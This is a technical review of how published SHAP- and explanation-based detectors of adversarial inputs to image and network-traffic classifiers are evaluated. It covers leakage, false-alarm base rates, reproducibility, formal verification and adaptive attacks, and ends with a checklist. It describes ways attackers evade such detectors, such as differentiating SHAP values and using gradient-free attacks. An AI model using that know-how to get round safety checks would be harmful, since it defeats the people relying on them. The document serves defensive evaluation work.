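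A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the test set. In *An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples*, Nguyen, Do Hoang and colleagues (2023) attacked a network-traffic classifier with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and JSMA. They used SHAP to choose which traffic features the detector received and to explain its predictions, but didn't give it SHAP values as input, so their results don't measure detection from attribution vectors. The detector was 99.46% accurate on held-out data from the same collection. On a separate test set, its accuracy fell to 65.68% and it caught only 2.37% of attacks. The reported figures imply that it caught about 32 of 1,348 attacks and flagged about 140 of 2,895 normal records, so it was about twice as likely to flag a normal record as an attack.

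One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues balanced the data before splitting it into training and test sets. They used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between similar real ones, so an artificial attack in the test set could lie between two real attacks from the training set. Their own explanation is that the classifier performed poorly on new traffic and that they used small samples to choose features and generate attacks. Whatever the cause, a builder should split the data first and create artificial examples only from the training set.

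Figures from secondary sources also need checking. The same paper gives Ko and Lim's accuracy on FGSM at ε = 0.1 as 99.23%, but the original figure is 92.33%.

### Controls for errors and noise

A successful attack differs from a correctly classified clean input in several ways at once. The classifier is wrong, the input contains added noise, and that noise follows the loss gradient. A detector could respond to any of these and score equally well in the usual test. Three extra groups of inputs can tell them apart:

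| Input | If it detects classifier errors | If it detects any added noise | If it detects attack perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, misclassified | Flags it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Random noise, label still correct | Passes it | Flags it | Passes it |
| Failed attack, label still correct | Passes it | Flags it | Flags it |
| Successful attack | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |

Real detectors will fall between these pure cases, so the builder should report the share of inputs flagged in each group at the threshold chosen for ordinary clean inputs.

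The 661 CIFAR-10 test images that Fidel and colleagues apparently left out would be enough to estimate the share of misclassified clean inputs that the detector flags, with a standard error of at most about two percentage points. The builder should also compute the AUC for adversarial inputs against these misclassified images. If the AUC were 0.97 against correctly classified clean images but 0.60 against misclassified ones, the detector would mostly be detecting the classifier's mistakes.

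Misclassified clean images often have low confidence, while many PGD images have high confidence, so a detector could separate the two groups by confidence alone. The builder can reduce this problem by matching each adversarial input with a misclassified clean input of the same predicted class and similar confidence. An error detector can still help an operator who wants to send doubtful inputs to a person, but it shouldn't be described as an attack detector.

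To make random noise that matches FGSM, the builder adds +ε or −ε to each input value at random, which gives the noise the same L∞ and L2 size as the attack. PGD and BIM change input values by different amounts, so for these attacks it is better to keep the amounts and randomise only the signs. The builder should then clip the noisy copies in the same way as the adversarial images. Random noise of this size seldom changes the predicted label, and the builder should exclude the few copies where it does.

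Randomizing the signs also destroys the perturbation's spatial pattern. Attack perturbations may be smoother than random noise in some places, and an image detector could respond to that difference. A closer control applies the perturbation made for one image to another image and keeps only the results whose predicted label doesn't change. This preserves the pattern but breaks its connection to the gradient for the new image.

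**Failed attacks** have the same size and origin as successful ones but leave the label unchanged. A detector that flags both at the same rate is responding to the perturbation, not to the change of class. Ko and Lim removed failed attacks from their test, as did Fidel and colleagues, so their results can't show whether their detectors do this. Flagging a failed attack is a false alarm for an operator who only wants correct labels, but a useful warning for one who wants to know when the system is under attack.

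File formats can produce a misleading result in all of these tests. The pixels of an ordinary image have whole-number values from 0 to 255, but an attack usually produces fractions. For example, one FGSM step with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves a pixel by 25.5 levels, which leaves it halfway between two whole values unless clipping changes it. A detector might recognise the fractions rather than the attack. Before computing any attributions, the builder should round the adversarial images to whole levels, save and reload every image in the same format, and check that the attacks still work.

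### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that passes these controls can be impractical if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πt / [ πt + (1 − π)f ]

Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial. In 100,000 inputs there are then 100 attacks and 99,900 clean inputs.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
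|---|---|---|---|
| t = 95%, f = 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| t = 100%, f = 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| t = 95%, f = 0.5% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| t = 99.48%, f = 0.45% | about 99 | about 450 | 18% |

The last row uses the FGSM result of Sharma and colleagues. Their detector raises far fewer false alarms than the one in the first row, but more than four in five of its alarms would still be false. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% hardly helps, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth makes an alarm about eight times as likely to be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%.

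These shares are also uncertain. The 0.45% comes from 45 false alarms in 10,000 clean records, and sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 0.33% and 0.60%. The share of alarms that are real could then be anywhere from 14% to 23%, even if ordinary traffic resembles the test records, which is doubtful because those records seem to have all been malicious. The range is even wider for Saito and Wang's random forest. Its 99.81% accuracy on untargeted BIM is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 0.38%, so between 21% and 100% of its alarms would be real at this attack rate.

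If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean inputs, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires at least 3,000 clean inputs, and more if any of them raises a false alarm. The 1,000 clean images in each round of Bhusal and colleagues' test would be too few.

An operator can make a detector more useful by counting alarms for each user or device. With a false positive rate of 0.45%, a harmless user who sends 50 inputs has about a 0.2% chance of triggering three or more alarms, if the errors are independent. With a rate of 5%, the chance is about 46%. Errors often aren't independent, because one unusual camera or device can trigger many false alarms, so the operator should measure how alarms cluster in clean traffic before relying on these counts. Counting alarms also doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one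 successful input.

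## Testing whether a detector holds when settings and attackers change

A published detection rate usually comes from one configuration of a detector, tested by its builders against attackers who did not try to evade it. An operator will run the detector on another machine, perhaps with other settings, and an attacker may study it before attacking. The clearest tests under these conditions come from detectors related to the SHAP detector. These use other kinds of explanation or work directly with a network's pixels and activations.

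### Reproducing AmI

AmI, short for "Attacks Meet Interpretability", is a detector of adversarial inputs to face recognition models that Tao, Ma and colleagues presented in 2018. It doesn't use SHAP values. AmI finds neurons that respond to features a person would recognise, such as eyes and noses, then builds a copy of the classifier that amplifies those neurons and weakens the others. If the copy and the original identify the face as different people, AmI flags the image.

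In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) re-ran AmI with the original code and data. With the default settings, they could not reproduce the reported detection rates for any of the attacks. They then changed one parameter, β, until the rates matched.

| Attack | Reported rate | Rerun at the default, β = 60 | β that matches the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
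| Patch, first target | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, next target | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next target | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| BIM | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

β controls how strongly the copy amplifies the chosen neurons. If a neuron's activation is s standard deviations above the minimum, AmI multiplies it by 2.15 − e^(−s/β). For s = 3, the factor is 1.20 at β = 60, 1.37 at β = 12 and 1.60 at β = 5. According to Ma and Ye, the original paper doesn't define β or mention changing it.

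They conclude that the reported rates came from tuning β. The match makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because if detection rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will reproduce almost any rate above the one at the default setting. The bigger problem for an operator is that the detector needs a separate β for most of the attacks, and nobody knows in advance which attack is coming.

Tuning appears to have no downside in this table because the original test set contained only adversarial images, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye therefore also counted outcomes for images perturbed by the Carlini-Wagner attack, including those the classifier still labelled correctly.

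| Original classifier | Amplified copy | Does AmI flag it? | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 10 | 4,948 |
| Fooled | Right | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Fooled | Wrong in the same way | No | 3 | 0 |
| Fooled | Wrong in a different way | Yes | 6 | 1,320 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that didn't. Those were failed attacks, so 92% isn't a false positive rate on untouched photographs. But the copy named the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 images, so it would probably disagree with the classifier about most untouched photographs too. A copy that named people at random would also detect nearly all successful attacks, because it would almost always disagree with the classifier.

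The two columns cover different sets of images, with 2,441 missing from the first. β has no effect on the original classifier, yet 13 images fooled it in the first column and 1,320 in the second. Either the missing images include nearly all the fooled ones, or the two runs of the attack differed.

Nicholas Carlini reported in 2019 that AmI does not resist the Carlini-Wagner attack. Ma and Ye reply that he used the default β, and that β = 5 catches the three images AmI missed at β = 60. This is weak evidence for AmI, because at β = 5 it flags 93% of all the images, and a detector that flagged 93% at random would catch all three about 80% of the time.

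Ma and Ye also report that AmI's results depend on the operating system and the deep learning framework. Their counts appear to be running totals. If so, AmI detected two of three fooling images on Windows with PyTorch, two of four on a Mac with PyTorch and none of four on Linux with Caffe. These are too few images to show a difference between Windows and Mac. The Caffe result may have nothing to do with Linux, because the PyTorch and Caffe versions of the face network are different classifiers with different accuracy.

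SHAP detectors have similar weak points. For example, a library may return the classes in a different order after an update. A builder can catch such problems by storing a few hundred clean and adversarial inputs with their detector scores, then recomputing the scores after any change of machine, framework or library. If the scores change, the false positive rate at the old threshold is no longer known.

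### What a test score can't rule out

Even a detector that behaves identically in every setting can score almost perfectly on a test and still miss adversarial inputs very close to every clean one. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 integer levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images, and a test tries only a handful of them. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, there would still be about 10²⁷⁸⁰ such images around a single photograph. The test images also come from a few known attacks, so they aren't a fair sample of what an attacker might send.

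Joosse (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, used a solver called Marabou to check 200 handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit, Joosse tested whether any image within 0.002 of the original at every pixel would make the classifier choose a wrong digit while the detector called the image clean. Given a set of equations and inequalities, a solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Marabou can represent ReLU networks exactly because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces.

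The classifier was a network with 32 hidden units and an accuracy of 95.7%. Joosse trained nine detectors to recognise FGSM inputs with ε = 0.1, pairing each of three models (a linear SVM, a network with one layer of 10 units and a network with two layers of 32 units) with each of three kinds of input (pixels, hidden activations and logits). Ordinary testing used 9,540 clean images and an adversarial copy of each.

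| Detector reads | Detector | Test accuracy | Clean test images flagged | Digits with an undetected adversarial input nearby (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Linear SVM | 0.8926 | 9.6% | 192 |
| Pixels | One layer of 10 | 0.9983 | 0% | 200 |
| Pixels | Two layers of 32 | 0.9999 | 0% | 200 |
| Hidden activations | Linear SVM | 0.6992 | 26.1% | 116 |
| Hidden activations | One layer of 10 | 0.9456 | 4.4% | 193 |
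| Hidden activations | Two layers of 32 | 0.9785 | 2.0% | 196 |
| Logits | Linear SVM | 0.6219 | 40.2% | 175 |
| Logits | One layer of 10 | 0.8772 | 13.2% | 183 |
| Logits | Two layers of 32 | 0.9295 | 8.1% | 192 |

The best detector in the ordinary test took pixels as input and made two errors on 19,080 images, but the solver found an adversarial input that it missed near every one of the 200 digits. The best activation-based detector, which is closer to a SHAP detector, had an accuracy of 0.9785, and the solver found adversarial inputs that it missed near 196 of the digits.

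Among the nine detectors, those that missed fewer FGSM inputs tended to have more digits with an undetected input nearby (correlation −0.80). Joosse attributes this to the detectors overfitting to FGSM. False alarms may account for part of the correlation, because a detector that flags more inputs of every kind leaves fewer undetected. The SVM on hidden activations did best in the solver's test, but it flagged a quarter of the clean images.

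The perturbation size also differed. The training attacks changed pixels by up to 0.1, fifty times the solver's limit of 0.002, so the detectors may miss tiny changes made by any method. Testing them on FGSM with ε = 0.002 would have shown whether the attack method mattered or only the perturbation size.

An undetected adversarial input is one that the classifier gets wrong, so the 200 out of 200 result means the classifier must misclassify some image within 0.002 of every digit tested. It probably got about nine of the 200 wrong before any change. The result is surprising for the rest, since 0.002 is only about half of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Anyone repeating the test should save each image the solver finds as an ordinary file and run it through the real classifier and detector.

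Joosse points out that an adversarial input can exist and still be hard for an attacker to find. The thesis also covers only one small network and one dataset. Even so, the solver proved for 84 digits that the SVM on hidden activations flags every wrong answer within the limit, which no ordinary test can prove.

The same proof is possible in principle for a SHAP detector. If the detector explains logits at the penultimate layer, the attribution vector is a linear function of the activations, so the solver has to handle only one extra linear layer. A detector that explains probabilities is harder to verify because softmax isn't piecewise linear. In both cases, the main obstacle is size. A ResNet-56 has thousands of times as many units as Joosse's classifier, and the difficulty of the proof can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

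### Differentiating SHAP values

Fidel and colleagues did not test their detector against attackers who know about it, but suggested that such attacks would be hard because computing SHAP values isn't differentiable. Gradient-based attacks rely on knowing how a small change in the input would affect a score, so the lack of differentiability would be an obstacle if it were true.

SHAP values computed on the penultimate layer are differentiable with respect to the network's input, except at the kinks introduced by its ReLUs, which don't prevent attacks such as FGSM and PGD. If the explained outputs are logits, each SHAP value is W_jk(hⱼ − μⱼ), so its derivative with respect to the activation hⱼ is the constant W_jk. If the explained outputs are probabilities, the exact SHAP value is an average of finitely many softmax outputs, which is a smooth function of the activations. Derivatives may still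 be unavailable in software that returns SHAP values as plain numbers, but only because of how the software is written.

Attributions for the input layer are harder to differentiate because methods such as integrated gradients already contain the network's gradient, so differentiating them requires second derivatives. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses such derivatives to test how stable attributions are, so this requirement is no barrier either.

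Some detectors contain steps with no useful gradient, such as Lin and Yu's bitmaps or a random forest. Such steps can make a model look more robust than it is, as results on tree-based classifiers show. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost classifiers, whose output stays constant over small regions and then jumps. They measured robustness as the average accuracy over perturbations from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On phishing web addresses, where clean accuracy was 0.981, robustness was 0.980 against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the classifier. Against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, it was 0.362. They call the high figure an artefact because ZOO's gradient estimates were close to zero almost everywhere.

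Poorly chosen settings can weaken a standard attack. On network-traffic data, Rajhans and Khawarev found that ten PGD steps of 0.01 lowered a neural network's robustness score to 0.761, while a single FGSM step lowered it to 0.713. With steps of 0.05, PGD lowered the score to 0.679. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM could use the full limit of up to 0.3. This explains the result better than clipping at small perturbation limits, which is the explanation Rajhans and Khawarev give. A high detection rate against PGD therefore means little unless the steps could reach the limit and the attack fooled the classifier at a plausible rate.

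### Explanations that change while the prediction doesn't

An explanation can change even when the prediction stays the same. Sarpong and Commey summarise results in which a tiny perturbation greatly changes gradient-based attributions of a ReLU network while barely affecting its output. For example, two ReLUs can compute f(x) = |x|, which has the same output at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01, but its gradient is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second.

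Exact SHAP values for a ReLU network can't jump as the input changes, because they are averages of differences between the network's outputs, which are continuous. They can still change quickly, because the output can. If the prediction stays nearly constant, so does their sum, but individual values can rise and fall by large amounts that cancel out. A detector may then flag an input after a harmless change, such as mild camera noise, and an attacker could cause false alarms deliberately.

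Rajhans and Khawarev propose an index for this kind of instability. Let D(ε) be the average absolute change in the SHAP values at perturbation size ε. The index is

1 − average over ε of [ D(ε) / D(ε_max) ]

The XGBoost phishing classifier had an index of 0.111, although its robustness score against ZOO was 0.980. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that robust predictions and stable explanations are separate properties and researchers should measure both.

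The conclusion is sound, but the two numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. The 0.980 is an artefact of a weak attack. The 0.111 means that the average change over the whole range was 89% of the change at the largest perturbation, so most of the change came at small perturbations, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. The index would be close to 0 if every SHAP value changed by 0.001 at the smallest perturbation and no further, and 0.5 if the change grew steadily from 0 to 5, even though the SHAP values would have changed far more in the second case. Most of the results also come from single runs. On one dataset where the researchers repeated the test five times, the random forest and XGBoost differed by 0.025 ± 0.082, which is well within the noise.

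Perturbations too weak to lower XGBoost's accuracy still changed its SHAP values substantially. XGBoost models are tree ensembles, so this result doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a neural network.

Stability also depends on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks for chest X-rays, all with an AUC above 99%. InceptionV3 was the most stable under LayerCAM, which highlights regions of the image, with an overlap score of 0.777. Under a similar method, Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, and InceptionV3's score was 17.3% lower than under LayerCAM. Neither method produces SHAP values, but the result is a good reason to measure stability with the detector's own explainer and background set rather than assume it from another paper.

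More stable explanations may not make a better detector, because a detector also needs the attributions to change when an attack succeeds. An explainer that smooths out every small perturbation could remove that signal. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that on ImageNet its method was about 90 times as stable under adversarial changes as the next best, but that test covers only perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged.

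### Using several explanation methods at once

One defense against manipulated explanations is to use several explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) report in their survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, that an average of several methods' explanations is harder to manipulate than a single explanation. In *ExAD*, Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a detector that uses several methods.

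ExAD explains each prediction with five methods. None is a routine from the SHAP library, but Saito and Wang treated one of them, integrated gradients, as a way of computing SHAP values. ExAD has a small detector for each combination of method and class, so a dataset with ten classes needs 50. When the classifier labels an image "cat", the five "cat" detectors each check one explanation, and ExAD flags the image if any detector classifies its explanation as abnormal. Vardhan and colleagues built two versions, one that learns from labelled attacks and one that uses autoencoders trained on clean images.

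On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, both versions caught at least 98% of the adversarial images from six standard attacks and flagged between 0.62% and 1.08% of clean images. The autoencoder version flagged at most 0.85% of clean images, roughly in line with its thresholds. These allowed each of its five autoencoders at most 0.2% false alarms on validation data, for a total of at most 1%. Adding more explanation methods would therefore require setting stricter thresholds or accepting more false alarms.

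Vardhan and colleagues made only 100 adversarial images per attack, so a detector that caught all of them could still miss 3% of such images in general. The BIM attack had a perturbation limit of 0.3, which is nearly ten times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The false positive rates cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly, which leaves out 15% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. When the supervised version was trained on a single Carlini-Wagner attack, its detection rate for one unseen attack fell to 86%.

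Vardhan and colleagues then tested the supervised version against an attacker who knew the defence and tried to make one of the five explanations look normal. The detection rate ranged from 88.61% to 99.67%, depending on the explanation method targeted. The detector for that method usually failed, as did some that used similar methods. Detectors that used a different kind of method still caught most of the images, which suggests that the variety of explanations matters more than their number.

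At the lower end, about 11% of these images evaded detection, compared with at most 2% for the standard attacks. The researchers also tried to manipulate all five explanations together but failed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people who didn't build the defence would also fail. A detector that applies this idea to SHAP values should probably combine them with a different kind of evidence, since two SHAP explainers at the same layer are likely to fail together.

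### A certificate for attributions

A proof would not depend on which attacks had been tried. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) provides one for one kind of classifier, the random subspace ensemble. The ensemble makes many copies of an input, keeps k of the d features in each copy, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A base model labels every copy, and the ensemble outputs the most common label.

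The importance score of feature i is the share of copies that contain i and vote for the winning label, divided by k. Suppose a text has four words and each copy keeps two, so there are six possible copies. The base model votes "positive" on every copy that contains word 1 and on the copy that contains words 2 and 3.

| Word | Copies with this word that vote "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 1/4 |
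| 2 | 2 of 6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | 1/12 |

The scores sum to 2/3, the share of all copies that vote "positive", so they have the additivity property. They aren't Shapley values, because word 4 gets a positive score even though it never influences a vote. Wang and Jia prove that the scores nevertheless rank the features in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values. Computing them takes almost no extra work, because the votes already exist.

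If an attacker flips the ensemble's label by changing at most T features, the certificate gives a minimum number of those changed features that must appear among the e features with the highest scores. For example, if the minimum is 2 for T = 3 and e = 5, the five top-scoring words include at least two of the three that the attacker changed. Changing a word affects only the votes of copies that contain it, so the attacker needs many of those copies to vote for the new label, and that raises the changed words' scores.

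In Wang and Jia's tests on three text datasets, the certified share of changed words rose when the method reported more words and fell when the attacker could change more words. The certificates rely on random sampling, so they hold with 99% confidence.

The certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean or adversarial, since every input has some highest-scoring features. Computing it requires the original input, which an operator with a suspicious text doesn't have. It therefore measures how reliable the scores are on known examples and doesn't confirm individual alarms. It also doesn't cover SHAP values for an ordinary classifier.

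The guarantee is also of no use against gradient-sign attacks. FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so almost all the pixels in any top-scoring list would be changed ones, and finding them there would be uninformative. The guarantee suits attacks that replace a few words or cover a small part of an image.

### A checklist for judging a published detector

Two omissions matter most. As AmI shows, a detection rate is no evidence that a detector works without a false positive rate on ordinary clean inputs. The results also apply only to attackers who don't know the detector, unless the evaluation includes a serious test by one who does. The other checks mostly determine how far to trust the numbers.

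1. Look for one fixed group of settings behind all the results. If the researchers retuned a parameter or threshold for each attack, an operator would have to guess the attack in advance.
2. Find the false positive rate on untouched inputs, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Then check how many clean inputs it rests on.
3. Work out how many alarms would be real at a plausible attack rate.
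4. Check the strength of the attacks. The paper should give the perturbation limit and its scale, the number and size of the steps, and how often each attack fooled the classifier. It should also test several limits, including small ones.
5. Read the worst result for an attack family that the researchers left out of training, not only the average. PGD doesn't count as unseen if the detector trained on BIM.
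6. Ask whether SHAP values improved the result. This requires a detector trained on the same layer's activations and another trained on the image alone, both tuned as carefully as the SHAP detector.
7. See how the detector treats classifier errors, random noise and failed attacks, which show what it responds to.
8. Make sure that each clean input and its adversarial copies stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data.
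9. Look for the details needed to recompute a vector: the explainer, background set, layer, explained output, class order and library version. The results should also survive a new background set drawn in the same way.
10. Judge the adaptive test by its effort. The attacker should target the classifier and the detector together, with at least one method that doesn't need gradients. Allowing larger perturbations should make the attack succeed more often, and if it doesn't, the attack itself is probably faulty.
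11. Treat "not differentiable" as a claim to check, both in the mathematics and in the tests.
12. If the paper offers a proof, write down which classifier, which changes to the input and which conclusion it covers, then compare these with the intended use.
13. Search for a reproduction by other people on other machines. If there isn't one, run the released code on a few hundred inputs before relying on the reported figures.
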